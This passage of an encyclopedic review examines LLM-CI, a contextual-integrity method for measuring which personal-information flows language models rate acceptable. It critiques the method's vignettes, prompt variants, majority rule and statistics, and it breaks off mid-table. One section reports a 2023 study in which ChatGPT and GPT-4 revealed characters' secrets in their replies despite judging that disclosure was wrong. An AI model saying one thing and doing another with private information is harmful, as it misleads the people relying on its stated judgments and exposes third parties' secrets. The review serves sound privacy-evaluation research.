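# LLM-CI: measuring the privacy norms that language models express

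## Contextual integrity and the surveys behind LLM-CI

LLM-CI is a method, with accompanying software, for finding out which transfers of personal information a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) rates as acceptable. Yan Shvartzshnaider, Vasisht Duddu and John Lacalamita, of York University and the University of Waterloo in Canada, introduced it in September 2024 in the paper *LLM-CI*. The method gives a model thousands of one-sentence scenarios, each in several wordings, and keeps a judgment only if the model gives it for most of the wordings.

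The scenarios take their structure from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. The theory defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information. A flow is appropriate when it follows the norms of its social setting, such as medicine, education or family life. People routinely share sensitive information without concern, so long as it goes where they expect, whereas many other accounts of privacy hold that the less such information moves, the better. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, used the theory to explain why surveillance in public places can violate privacy.

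### One flow, five parameters

Contextual integrity describes an information flow with five parameters. When a patient shares medical data with a doctor for a check-up, the patient is both the sender and the subject (the person the information is about). The doctor is the recipient, medical data is the information type, and the check-up is the transmission principle (the condition under which the information moves).

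If a colleague receives the same data about the same patient instead of the doctor, the flow is different, and the norm that made the first one unremarkable doesn't cover it. The same is true if the doctor still receives the data, but for publication rather than a check-up. Whether the new flow breaches a norm depends on all five values together. A patient can probably tell a colleague about a diagnosis over lunch without breaching a norm, but a clinic that tells the same colleague probably breaches one. This is why *Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025), a paper criticising how machine-learning researchers use the theory, insists that leaving out any one parameter makes the analysis inconclusive.

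A flow that breaches a norm may still be legitimate, because new technologies constantly breach old norms and some of those norms should be dropped. An analysis therefore has two steps. In the first, which is descriptive, the analyst writes down the flow, finds the established norm and compares them. In the second, the CI heuristic, the analyst judges whether the flow is legitimate even though it breaks the norm. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu set out three levels for this step. The analyst considers first who gains and who loses from the new flow, then how it affects values such as fairness and democracy, and finally whether it serves the purposes of the setting. The analyst can then reject the flow or revise the norm.

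Their example is the US requirement that physicians report certain diseases to the authorities. Patients may well find this inappropriate because it reduces their confidentiality, yet it serves the public-health purposes of medicine. The law alone doesn't settle the matter either, since photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate that person's privacy. LLM-CI collects ratings of flows, which can be used in the first step, but it does not carry out the second.

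### What people said about smart homes and toys

Applying the theory to real technology requires finding out what the norms are, and one common tool for this is the factorial vignette survey. Each vignette is a one-sentence scenario that describes an information flow. Researchers list values for each parameter, and a program combines them into vignettes. Respondents then rate each vignette on a Likert scale, an ordered set of answers that here runs from unacceptable to acceptable. Because two vignettes can differ in a single value, comparing their ratings shows how much that value matters.

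*Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues, 2018) built its survey from information flows involving internet-connected household devices. The senders were eight devices, including a fitness tracker, a door lock and a refrigerator. The eight recipients ranged from the owner's immediate family to government intelligence agencies. The survey used nine types of information and twelve transmission principles, plus a control with no condition. The subject was always the device's owner. In a typical vignette, a fitness tracker records its owner's exercise routine and sends it to the owner's doctor, provided the owner has consented. The researchers removed combinations that made no sense for devices then on the market, such as a refrigerator reporting a heart rate, which left 3,840 flows.

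The 3,840 sentences were too many for one person to rate, so each respondent rated 82 flows involving one device and one type of information. The researchers recruited 2,000 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 1,731 who passed an attention check. Respondents rated each flow on a five-point scale from −2 ("completely unacceptable") to 2 ("completely acceptable").

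Most flows received negative average ratings. Consent was the only condition with a positive average for every recipient, between 0.58 and 1.38. An emergency also made most flows acceptable, though not flows to intelligence agencies. Advertising and indefinite storage had the lowest averages, which ranged across recipients from −1.51 to −1.24 for advertising and from −1.53 to −0.87 for indefinite storage. Respondents rated flows with either of these conditions lower than flows with no stated condition.

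There were also signs that the parameters work in combination, as the theory predicts. Eating habits scored −0.35 when a refrigerator sent them and between −0.73 and −0.53 when any other device did. The difference is small, and the authors warn that such pairings of device and information did not have a consistent effect. The high scores for consent should also be interpreted cautiously. One respondent remarked afterwards that a customer can "consent" by ticking a box under a policy they have never read, and began to doubt whether that should count.

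A year later, *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of Privacy Regulation* (Apthorpe, Varghese and Feamster, 2019) applied the same survey method to the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which restricts how online services collect data from children under 13. The researchers took their transmission principles from the government's compliance guide for businesses, such as that the parent gives verifiable consent or that the company keeps the data secure. They combined these with five children's devices, twelve types of information and two recipients (the manufacturer or a third-party service provider). After they again removed the implausible flows, 1,056 remained, and 195 American parents rated them on the same scale from −2 to 2.

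Parents mostly disliked flows with no condition but accepted the same flows once a COPPA condition was attached, which raised ratings by an average of 0.73 points. Conditions about notice and consent scored 0.43 points higher than conditions about confidentiality and security. Contextual advertising was the exception, with negative averages for almost every device, recipient and type of information. That counts in the law's favour, because COPPA allows this use without parental consent only for things like cookies and usernames, none of which were in the survey. Parents under 45 gave an average rating of 0.48, compared with −0.17 among older parents. Parents who already knew of COPPA rated flows 0.75 points higher than those who did not, perhaps because they assumed the law was protecting them.

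The smart-home survey is more reliable than the toy survey because it had about 37 responses per question, while the toy survey had about six per flow. Six ratings per flow are enough to compare consent with security by averaging over hundreds of flows. But they provide very little evidence about any single flow, and LLM-CI asks models to judge single flows. For example, only eleven parents rated the vignettes about children's birthdays, which received unusually low ratings.

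The surveys also don't cover every vignette in LLM-CI. Shvartzshnaider and colleagues generated every combination of the parameter values, including those the survey designers had discarded as implausible, which produced 6,912 smart-home vignettes and 1,800 about children's devices. At least 3,072 of the smart-home vignettes and 744 of those about children's devices have no human rating.

The scores are also not a reliable guide to other settings. For *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), Tran, Lu and colleagues asked 300 American ChatGPT users to rate scenarios in which someone shares their chat logs. Consent, anonymisation and the removal of identifying details changed the ratings. The recipient (a hospital or a technology company) and the purpose (research or advertising) had no detectable effect, though both had mattered a great deal in the smart-home survey.

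The 2018 paper's title describes its work as discovering norms. Seven years later, Shvartzshnaider, who co-wrote it, was more cautious, arguing with Duddu that crowd ratings are preferences, which can be a starting point for finding norms but can't replace them. For example, a survey could find that most patients object to disease reporting, and the practice could still be legitimate. On this view, the averages above are good evidence of what certain Americans found acceptable in 2018 and 2019, but weaker evidence of what contextual integrity means by a norm.

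### ConfAIde, the earlier attempt with language models

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on privacy vignettes a year before LLM-CI. Its benchmark, ConfAIde, has four tiers. The first asks how sensitive a type of information is, with no context. The second uses 98 vignettes based on a template from an earlier survey by Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum. In one, a doctor collects information about your health to treat you. The model estimates, from −100 to 100, how much people would agree that the scenario meets their privacy expectations. A variant of this tier expands each vignette into a short story. In the third tier, one character knows another's secret and has some reason to tell a third character. In the fourth, the model writes up a meeting at which people discussed a secret before the person it concerned came in.

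Five crowd workers judged each item in the first three tiers, and the researchers computed the correlation between these answers and those of six models. A correlation of 1 means that the human and model answers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

| What the model judges | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of information, no context | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
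| The 98 one-sentence vignettes | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.16 to 0.59 |
| The same vignettes as short stories | 0.76 | 0.74 | −0.03 to 0.76 |
| Whether to reveal someone's secret | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.10 |

Mireshghallah and colleagues read this to mean that agreement falls as the tasks get harder. The overall trend is as they describe, but five of the six models agreed with people more when the bare vignette became a story, so some of the low correlation on the 98 vignettes may come from how little information a single sentence gives the model. The last row also makes agreement look worse than it is, because the crowd workers wanted the secret kept in 261 of the 270 scenarios, and correlation is a poor measure of agreement when one side hardly varies.

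More worryingly, ChatGPT's behaviour often did not match its stated judgments. It gave the wrong answer in only 4% of scenarios when asked directly whether it was all right to share the secret. But when it had to write what the character should say, it revealed the secret at least once in ten attempts in 93% of scenarios, despite an instruction to consider privacy norms. GPT-4 did so in 22%. A model's stated judgment about an information flow can thus be a poor guide to what the model will do with the information, and vignettes can elicit only stated judgments. These models date from 2023 or earlier and have long been superseded, but the problem has persisted. In a later benchmark, *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah (2026) reports that models instructed to respect privacy tend to share everything or nothing, where the context calls for a finer distinction.

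Shvartzshnaider and colleagues found ConfAIde insufficient for their purpose. Its 98 vignettes, drawn from a few sensitive settings, are too few to show how a model's judgment changes from one flow to the next. A more serious problem is that the vignettes specify only three of the theory's five parameters: the information type, an actor who collects it, and a use, with no separate sender. ConfAIde took this reduced set from Martin and Nissenbaum, who had dropped parameters to keep their sentences readable for survey respondents and said that a full application of the theory would need all five.

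LLM-CI also criticizes the question ConfAIde puts to models. ConfAIde asks what *people* would think, to avoid treating the model as a person with opinions. That suits a study of how well models match human ratings. LLM-CI aims to measure the judgment a model gives when someone asks it directly whether a flow is acceptable, and a model could predict public opinion quite well but answer that question differently.

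The last complaint is about prompt sensitivity, the tendency of a model's answer to change when the question changes in form but not in meaning. One of LLM-CI's prompts begins "Please indicate the extent to which this scenario is acceptable", and another begins "Please rate how acceptable this scenario is". A person would take these for the same question, but a model may rate a flow somewhat unacceptable in reply to the first and strongly unacceptable in reply to the second. The order of the answer options can matter too, since some models tend to choose the option in a certain position, such as the first. If "strongly acceptable" comes first, such a model's answers will seem permissive about privacy because of the order of the options.

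Mireshghallah and colleagues averaged their results over ten runs, which evens out the randomness in a model's replies to the same prompt but doesn't address the choice of prompt. Shvartzshnaider and colleagues point out that a carefully chosen wording could even produce a false appearance of agreement with human ratings. GPT-4's 0.47 on the 98 vignettes is therefore a result for one phrasing of the question, and the ConfAIde experiments don't show how much a different phrasing would have changed it.

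## The 2024 method, from scenario to accepted judgment

LLM-CI is a program with four modules. The vignette module generates scenarios and turns them into prompts. The inference module sends the prompts to a model, the clean-up module extracts a rating from each reply, and the analysis module counts and plots the ratings. One scenario from the smart-home set can illustrate every step. In it, a sleep monitor records its owner's location and sends it to the local police if the owner has consented.

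### Generating the vignettes

The vignette module takes its parameter values from the human surveys, and a script puts every combination into the same sentence template. In the smart-home set, eight senders, eight recipients, nine information types and twelve conditions combine to make 6,912 vignettes, including the one about the sleep monitor.

Shvartzshnaider and colleagues also list the survey's no-condition control as one of the values, but a thirteenth condition would bring the total to 7,488, so the smart-home set must leave it out. The set about children's devices seems to keep it. Five senders, two recipients, twelve information types and fourteen stated conditions make only 1,680 vignettes, so the reported 1,800 requires a fifteenth condition, presumably the empty one. As a result, the smart-home vignettes can't show whether a model rates advertising as worse than no stated condition,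 which the survey did show for people.

The module then adds a question about how acceptable the scenario is, the five options from strongly unacceptable to strongly acceptable, and an instruction to reply with only one of them. It also adds the formatting markers that each model uses around a user's message. The software comes with vignettes from four further surveys, on subjects such as location data and public records, but the 2024 experiments use only the two sets about devices.

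### Asking at temperature zero

A language model generates text one piece at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next piece. A setting called temperature controls how the program chooses among them. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable piece, so the same prompt should always produce the same reply. At temperature one, it picks at random according to the probabilities.

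Shvartzshnaider and colleagues tried temperatures of zero and one. At one, more replies contained no usable answer, and some ratings moved from "somewhat unacceptable" to "strongly unacceptable" or "neutral". At zero, the replies were repeatable, except those of the quantized models, which store their numbers at lower precision to run on cheaper hardware. The researchers chose zero for the main experiment, which has the advantage that if a model's rating changes between two wordings, the wording is almost certainly the cause.

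However, temperature zero hides how close the model was to giving a different answer. Suppose that, for the sleep monitor, a model gives "somewhat acceptable" a probability of 51% and "somewhat unacceptable" 49%. At temperature zero it will answer "somewhat acceptable" every time, just as it would if the probability were 99%.

Choosing between the most probable text and random sampling can change a study's conclusions. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small open models and measured how far their answers were from those of people in several countries. When the French model Mistral reasoned before answering, its mean squared difference from American answers was 0.188 with the most probable text and 0.022 with random sampling. The largest difference between any two countries in the study, Germany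 and Iran, was 0.069. So Mistral looked roughly like a Western country with random sampling, but with the most probable text it was further from Americans than any two countries were from each other. Libovický recommends collecting dozens of random samples per question.

Temperature zero is also less dependable now than it was in 2024. In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) asked current models to label 105 synthetic clinic documents with the staff roles allowed to receive them, and repeated each request five times with identical wording. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 don't accept a temperature setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models ran at zero wherever OpenAI's interface allowed it, but between 13 and 40 of 2,520 access decisions still changed between runs. A repeat of the LLM-CI study on such models would need several replies to each wording.

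### Extracting the ratings

Models often did not follow the instruction to reply with the rating alone. Typically, the model rated a flow "somewhat acceptable" and explained why, and the clean-up module keeps only the rating. In other replies, the model repeated all five options without choosing one. Shvartzshnaider and colleagues write that they reviewed all responses by hand, which can hardly mean that they read every reply separately, given the size of the experiment.

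The two sets together contain 8,712 vignettes. Nine models received each vignette in eleven wordings, and the tenth, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, received it in three, for a total of 888,624 prompts (862,488 plus 26,136). The researchers report 88,268 invalid replies, or 9.93%. That percentage matches the prompt total, which implies one reply per prompt.

The invalid replies were mostly of three kinds:

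- requests for more context, on the grounds that the scenario doesn't give enough information to decide
- statements that an AI language model can't offer a personal opinion, which the researchers attribute mostly to alignment (training a model to follow human preferences)
- nonsense, such as the single letter "s" or made-up ratings like "smoothly acceptable"

A nonsense reply shows that the model failed at the task, but a request for context may be the most sensible reply available. The sleep-monitor vignette doesn't specify whether the police are looking for a missing person or tracking a protester, and someone asked to rate it could reasonably want to know. LLM-CI counts that request as invalid, just as it does a reply of "s". The wording of the questions may also cause some of the refusals to give an opinion. Two of the eleven wordings ask how acceptable "you find" the scenario, while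 the others ask only how acceptable it is. It is hard to tell whether this matters, because the 2024 paper doesn't break down the invalid replies by wording.

### Eleven ways to ask

To measure prompt sensitivity, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues had ChatGPT rephrase the original question ten times. For each model and vignette, they then computed the variance of the ratings across the wordings. Variance is the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean, and it is zero when all the ratings are the same.

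Every model except GPT-4o mini showed noticeable variance. In the smart-home set, the median variance was between 0 and 0.5, and a quarter of the prompts fell between 0.5 and 1. The results for children's devices were similar. If the five options are one point apart, a variance of 0.6 could mean that nine wordings of the same question produced "somewhat unacceptable" and two produced "somewhat acceptable". Quantized and aligned models tended to vary most, and the researchers suggest that these models gave lower-quality replies.

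GPT-4o mini received only three of the eleven wordings, so its answers had far fewer chances to vary than those of a model that received all eleven. Its apparent consistency is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

### The rule for accepting a judgment

The multi-prompt assessment is the paper's main methodological proposal. It works as follows:

1. Write K variants of the prompt, which with the original makes K + 1. In the main experiment K is 10.
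2. Send all K + 1 prompts to the model and record the replies.
3. If a large enough share of the replies give the same rating, accept that rating. Otherwise, hold the vignette back.
4. Compare the accepted ratings to find out how each parameter affects them and which norms the model may have learned in training.

Step 3 can use either of two thresholds, a simple majority (at least 50%) or a super majority (at least 67%). With eleven valid replies, a simple majority requires six matching ratings and a super majority requires eight. The 2024 results use the simple majority, and the paper calls a rating that passes the threshold an "encoded norm".

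Suppose a model rates the sleep-monitor vignette "somewhat acceptable" in seven wordings, "neutral" in three and "somewhat unacceptable" in one. Seven out of eleven is 64%, so the vignette passes the first threshold but fails the second. Under the simple majority, the model's encoded norm for this flow is "somewhat acceptable", and the other four replies are ignored.

In *Investigating Privacy Bias in Training Data of Language Models*, a revision of the LLM-CI paper, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2024) reject the simpler approach of averaging the eleven ratings because an average would lose the information about appropriateness. They have a point, because if a model answers "strongly unacceptable" in half the wordings and "strongly acceptable" in the other half, the average is "neutral", a rating the model never gave. However, they do average in the same revision when they compare models with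 the ConfAIde survey, whose human scores are also averages. In *Position*, they list averaging and majority selection as possible remedies for prompt sensitivity.

Majority selection also loses information because it counts only identical ratings. It doesn't reflect that "somewhat unacceptable" is much closer to "strongly unacceptable" than to "strongly acceptable". The table below compares the example above with three more invented sets of replies, scored from −2 (strongly unacceptable) to 2 (strongly acceptable).

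| Replies to eleven wordings (invented) | Largest share | At least 50%? | At least 67%? | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 somewhat acceptable, 3 neutral, 1 somewhat unacceptable | 64% | yes | no | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 9 somewhat unacceptable, 2 somewhat acceptable | 82% | yes | yes | −0.64 | 0.60 |
| 5 somewhat unacceptable, 4 strongly unacceptable, 2 neutral | 45% | no | no | −1.18 | 0.51 |
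| 6 somewhat acceptable, 5 strongly unacceptable | 55% | yes | no | −0.36 | 2.23 |

In the third row, nine replies call the flow unacceptable and none call it acceptable, but LLM-CI would exclude the vignette. It would record the flow in the last row as "somewhat acceptable", even though the replies there contradict each other almost as much as possible. A rule that first checked whether the replies fell on the same side of neutral would handle both cases better.

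The threshold is also much easier to pass with three wordings than with eleven. A model that picked one of the five options at random would give at least two matching ratings out of three 52% of the time, but at least six out of eleven only 6% of the time. An encoded norm for GPT-4o mini is therefore based on much less evidence than one for any of the other nine models, even though the same 50% rule applies to all.

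The analysis module displays the accepted ratings as heatmaps, grids in which each coloured square is one information flow. It can also test whether two models' ratings differ by more than chance would explain. Some squares are grey because the model gave too few valid replies. The heatmaps require at least ten valid replies from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and all three from GPT-4o mini. If ten valid replies split five to five, two ratings both reach 50%, and the paper gives no rule for breaking the tie. It also doesn't explain how the grid shows a flow with enough valid replies but no majority.

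### How much the eleven wordings test

Shvartzshnaider and colleagues say that the variants should ideally cover the range of prompts likely to occur in practice. Their eleven wordings cover very little of that range. They replace "indicate" with "rate", "assess", "evaluate" or "determine", and they all require a single option with no further text. The scenario stays the same across the variants, so the study doesn't show whether a model would give the same rating if the sleep monitor "shared" the location with the police, or if the sentence began with the owner's consent.

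The 2024 version also kept the answer options in a fixed order, which is a more serious gap. A model that always chose the first option would pass even the stricter threshold on all 8,712 vignettes, and LLM-CI would report thousands of encoded norms even though the model's answers did not depend on the question. The revisions added reordering of the options.

Later work suggests that paraphrasing is one of the gentler tests. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) gave four families of open models questions about values and politics at temperature zero. They measured consistency as the share of variants that produce the most common answer, the same quantity that LLM-CI compares with its thresholds. It averaged 0.888 when they paraphrased the instruction and 0.328 when they reordered the options. The second figure may exaggerate the problem, because reordering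 also lowered consistency to 0.485 on factual questions, which seems too low for models that can answer many of them, and the paper is not clear about how it matched the moved options to their original meanings. But even a much smaller effect would mean that many judgments that pass the test with eleven paraphrases would fail if the options were reordered.

### Whether a consistent answer is a meaningful one

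In their revision, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu say the rule assumes that a model will respond more consistently to material it saw in training than to other material. They compare this to image or text classifiers, which tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. The assumption is plausible, but the 2024 experiments don't test it. A model can also be consistent for other reasons, such as a tendency to answer "somewhat unacceptable" to anything that mentions the police.

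Consistency has been easier to evaluate on questions with known answers. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions on finance, mostly from professional exams, and varied each one in up to ten ways. Of the models' 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1, and in most of those cases every variant produced the same wrong answer. Keeping only the consistent answers lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but raising the threshold further removed few of the remaining errors, because most of them had perfect consistency scores.

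The analogy with LLM-CI is loose. There is no answer key for what a sleep monitor may send to the police, and LLM-CI is meant to measure a model's judgment, whether or not it is right. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that raising the threshold from 50% to 67% would remove many stable quirks. A higher threshold removes answers that change with the wording, so it would keep a quirk that appears in every wording.

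Majority voting didn't reliably help with privacy decisions either. When Thornton and colleagues took the majority label from five identical requests, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly allowed 33 accesses to documents, compared with 34 to 57 in single runs. Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly allowed 66, more than in any of the five runs that went into the vote. "Wrongly" here means contrary to a policy one person wrote. The votes were also over repetitions of one wording, so the results are only indirect evidence about voting across paraphrases.

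*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports more encouraging results from tests of five versions of each prompt, written by five different models. Scores on a standard questionnaire about values varied by 9.3% between versions, while scores for decisions in concrete scenarios varied by only 2.5%. LLM-CI's vignettes are also concrete scenarios, though they ask for a rating instead of a decision. These percentages describe the stability of overall scores, which can stay about the same when individual answers change in opposite directions. The result therefore supports conclusions about hundreds of vignettes more than conclusions about one.

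*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) points out that using more prompts doesn't settle whether a model answers from an understanding of the question. For LLM-CI, agreement across wordings is therefore good evidence that a rating isn't an accident of one phrasing, but much weaker evidence that the model has learned a norm.

### The vignettes that fail

The 2024 paper says to "hold" a vignette that fails the threshold, and the revision says to discard it. Either way, the vignette drops out of the results, though it may be among the most informative. If a model's rating of the sleep monitor sending people's locations to the police depends on whether the prompt says "rate" or "assess", the model has no settled judgment about the practice, which a company planning to use it in a home assistant would want to know.

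Instability can also be a sign that the vignette leaves out something important. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi, Suciu and colleagues, 2025) examines how models judge whether sharing information is appropriate. In one case, an insurance agent sends clients' insurance information to a coworker in a direct message. The description specifies all five parameters of contextual integrity, but not whether the coworker needs the information or whether the company allows such messages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro called the flow appropriate after assuming that the company had suitable security rules, while the benchmark labels it inappropriate. When the researchers added details that resolved such ambiguities, the models' judgments became more accurate and less sensitive to the prompt. One of their three methods showed the correct label to the model that wrote the details, which makes that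 improvement less surprising, but it is still convincing that models sometimes give inconsistent answers because the question has more than one reasonable answer.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu recognise the risk of survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that pass a filter. They try to limit it by applying the same exclusion rule to every vignette. This prevents researchers from picking favourable cases, but it doesn't remove the bias, because the rule selects for flows on which the model answers consistently. If models' answers vary most on flows that people also find difficult, the accepted judgments will make the privacy norms that models express look more settled than they are.

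The simplest remedy is to publish the failures next to the judgments. The 2024 paper doesn't state how many vignettes the threshold excluded for each model. The website for the version published in 2026, *Privacy Bias in Language Models*, shows how the replies were distributed before filtering. In their comparisons of four models, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu leave a square blank if any model was inconsistent.

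## What ten models answered in 2024

Shvartzshnaider and colleagues gave ten models the smart-home and children's-device vignettes. Eight belong to the tulu-2 family, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2023. The other two are Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Newer models have replaced all ten, and current privacy tests such as *AgentCIScope* (2026) use Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6, so the 2024 answers are mainly useful for judging the method.

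### The eight tulu models

The eight tulu models cover every combination of three choices. One choice is size, either 7 billion ("7B") or 13 billion ("13B") parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

The models also differ in whether they went through direct preference optimization (DPO). For DPO, developers collect pairs of replies to the same prompt and mark which reply is better. Training then makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. Unlike reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method, DPO doesn't require first training a separate model to score replies.

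The last choice is compression by activation-aware weight quantization (AWQ). AWQ measures which parameters matter most to the model's output, then stores parameters at lower precision in a way that preserves those.

This design is sensible because any two of these models that differ in one respect share nearly everything else. But the comparison of models with and without DPO is narrower than the paper's labels suggest. Shvartzshnaider and colleagues call the models without DPO "base" or "non-aligned". A base model is normally one that has only learned to predict text, but the plain tulu-2 models had also been trained to respond to requests. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe making them by training Llama 2 on 326,154 examples of requests with suitable replies. About a third of these came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people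 had with ChatGPT. This training is called instruction tuning, and the LLM-CI paper lists it as an alignment technique.

Instruction tuning can change a model's behaviour more than DPO does. When Ivison and colleagues trained the 7B model on an older set of instructions, it produced toxic text in 39.9% of cases on a standard test. With the newer set the figure was 7.0%, and DPO reduced it to 0.5%. The LLM-CI comparison therefore measures what DPO adds to a model that already imitates a well-behaved chatbot, not the effect of alignment as a whole. A later release from the institute, *Tulu 3* (2024), gives the base, instruction-tuned and DPO versions separate names, which makes these two effects harder to confuse.

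### What the models rated acceptable

The paper illustrates its smart-home results with one sender, the fitness tracker, which appears in 864 of the 6,912 vignettes. Llama rated most of these flows "somewhat unacceptable". The main exception was when the owner had consented. Llama then rated most flows "somewhat acceptable", though not those to government intelligence agencies. It rated sharing audio or video of the owner "strongly unacceptable" if the recipient would store it indefinitely.

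GPT-4o mini was more permissive overall, but it still rated information flows for advertising or indefinite storage "somewhat" or "strongly unacceptable". It also rejected audio and video under many conditions.

Much of this resembles the human survey, but Llama was stricter about flows to intelligence agencies. The survey's respondents accepted even those flows on average if the owner had consented.

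The four uncompressed tulu models also rejected most fitness-tracker flows to intelligence agencies. Shvartzshnaider and colleagues suggest that this reflects strong public feeling when developers collected the training text. As support, they quote the survey's designers, who said they included police and intelligence agencies because of recent court cases. That explains why the agencies were in the survey, but it is hardly evidence about the training data.

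For children's devices, the same four models and the parents both rejected contextual advertising, but only the models rejected flows in which the company deletes the information. Some of the models' other ratings depended on model size, such as those for a smart watch that sends a child's birthday to a company with reasonable security procedures. The researchers speculate that age differences among the people who wrote the training text could explain this, because older parents in the toy survey found certain conditions more acceptable. Overall, however, parents under 45 in that survey gave much higher ratings than older parents.

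Compression could reverse a rating completely. Asked about a smart watch sending a child's emergency contact to the manufacturer with verifiable parental consent, the plain 7B model answered "strongly acceptable" and its compressed version "strongly unacceptable". Both 13B versions answered "somewhat acceptable". It seems more likely that at least one of the 7B ratings was an accident that persisted across eleven paraphrases than that compression reversed a norm the model had learned.

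### How often the models agreed

The paper also counts the flows on which models gave exactly the same rating.

| Models compared | Smart-home flows (of 6,912) | Children's-device flows (of 1,800) |
|---|---|---|
| All eight tulu models | 241 (3.5%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| All eight tulu models and Llama | 10 (0.1%) | 0 |
| All eight tulu models and GPT-4o mini | 207 (3.0%) | 3 (0.2%) |
| Llama and GPT-4o mini | 2,519 (36.4%) | 1,107 (61.5%) |

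Shvartzshnaider and colleagues conclude that agreement varies widely and that Llama and GPT-4o mini are the most aligned with each other. The second conclusion rests on comparing a pair of models with groups of eight or nine, and a larger group will almost always agree on fewer flows. A fair comparison would use pairs of tulu models, but the paper gives no counts for them.

The counts also have to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. Two models that chose randomly among the five options, with equal probability, would agree on 20% of flows. But real models favour some options, which raises the agreement expected by chance. For example, if two models each answered "somewhat unacceptable" 60% of the time and "somewhat acceptable" 40% of the time, and their choices were unrelated, they would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of flows.

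A common way to correct for this is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If chance agreement is 20%, the kappa between Llama and GPT-4o mini is 0.21 on the smart-home flows and 0.52 on the children's devices. If chance agreement is 52%, the values are −0.32 and 0.20. So their 36.4% agreement on the smart-home flows could be modest or worse than chance, depending on how often each model used each option. The paper plots those frequencies but doesn't calculate chance agreement from them.

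The same problem affects the 241 flows on which all eight tulu models agreed. If the models answered independently and every answer were equally likely, all eight would be expected to agree by chance on fewer than one flow. But if each model independently answered "strongly unacceptable" two thirds of the time, all eight would be expected to agree on about 270.

The majority rule may also lower the counts. All eight models can agree on a flow only if each has an accepted rating for it. If each model had an accepted rating for 80% of flows, independently of the others, all eight would have one for only 17%.

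Exact matching can also make models look further apart than they are. GPT-4o mini matched the tulu models on 207 of their 241 unanimous flows, but Llama matched them on only ten. The most likely explanation is that the tulu models' unanimous ratings were mostly extreme, such as "strongly unacceptable". Llama's ratings fell mainly into the two "somewhat" categories, so it could have rated the same flows "somewhat unacceptable" and still counted as disagreeing.

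### What the significance tests show

Shvartzshnaider and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether size, DPO and compression affect the ratings. The test takes the difference between two models' ratings of each flow, drops the flows with no difference, and ranks the rest by the size of the difference. It then adds up the ranks separately for the flows each model rated higher. If neither model tends to rate flows higher, the two sums should be about equal. The p-value is the probability of a gap between the sums at least as large as the observed one if there were no such tendency.

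Every comparison gave a p-value below 0.05, and most were far smaller. Comparing the plain 13B model with its DPO version gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁷⁷. The researchers conclude that size, DPO and compression all significantly affect the norms the models encode.

With thousands of pairs, though, a trivial difference can give a tiny p-value. Suppose two models give the same rating to 5,912 smart-home flows and differ by one step on the other 1,000. If the first model is more permissive on 600 of those and the second on 400, p is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, even though their average ratings differ by only 0.03 points on a five-point scale.

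A large p-value could be just as misleading. If two models gave opposite ratings to 2,000 flows, half in each direction, the sums would balance and the test would detect no difference. The weakest result in the size and DPO comparison, p = 0.00027 for the 7B model with and without DPO, may therefore hide many changes that cancel out.

The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but the vignettes reuse the same few phrases. The consent phrase appears in 576 of the smart-home vignettes, so one model's reaction to it counts hundreds of times. Comparing one 7B model with one 13B model can't separate the effect of size from ordinary differences between training runs. That would require several models of each size. It would also help to report how many ratings moved from one side of neutral to the other.

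*IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) provides somewhat better evidence about the effect of model size. It tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and two of Llama 3.1 on scenarios in which shared data concerns several people, and the larger models judged appropriateness better. However, the right answer was always that sharing was inappropriate, so part of this improvement could be because larger models were more inclined to give that answer.

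### Two inconsistencies in the results

The paper compares the plain 7B and 13B models three times, once alongside each set of modified models, and reports p-values of 1.65 × 10⁻³⁰⁵, 0 and 2.51 × 10⁻⁴⁶. The zero is probably a value too small for the software to represent. The third value may differ because each comparison included only flows for which all four of its models had an accepted rating, which would change the set of flows. But to weaken the result that much, the third set would have to be about a seventh the size of the first, if the models differed as consistently in both. The researchers may also have used different vignette sets, or made a mistake. The paper doesn't give the number of flows in each test, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

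The other inconsistency affects the main example of the effects of model size and DPO, in which a fitness tracker shares its owner's heart rate with the owner's immediate family in an emergency. The paper discusses this flow twice, citing the same figure both times.

| Model | Passage on size | Passage on DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | strongly unacceptable | strongly unacceptable |
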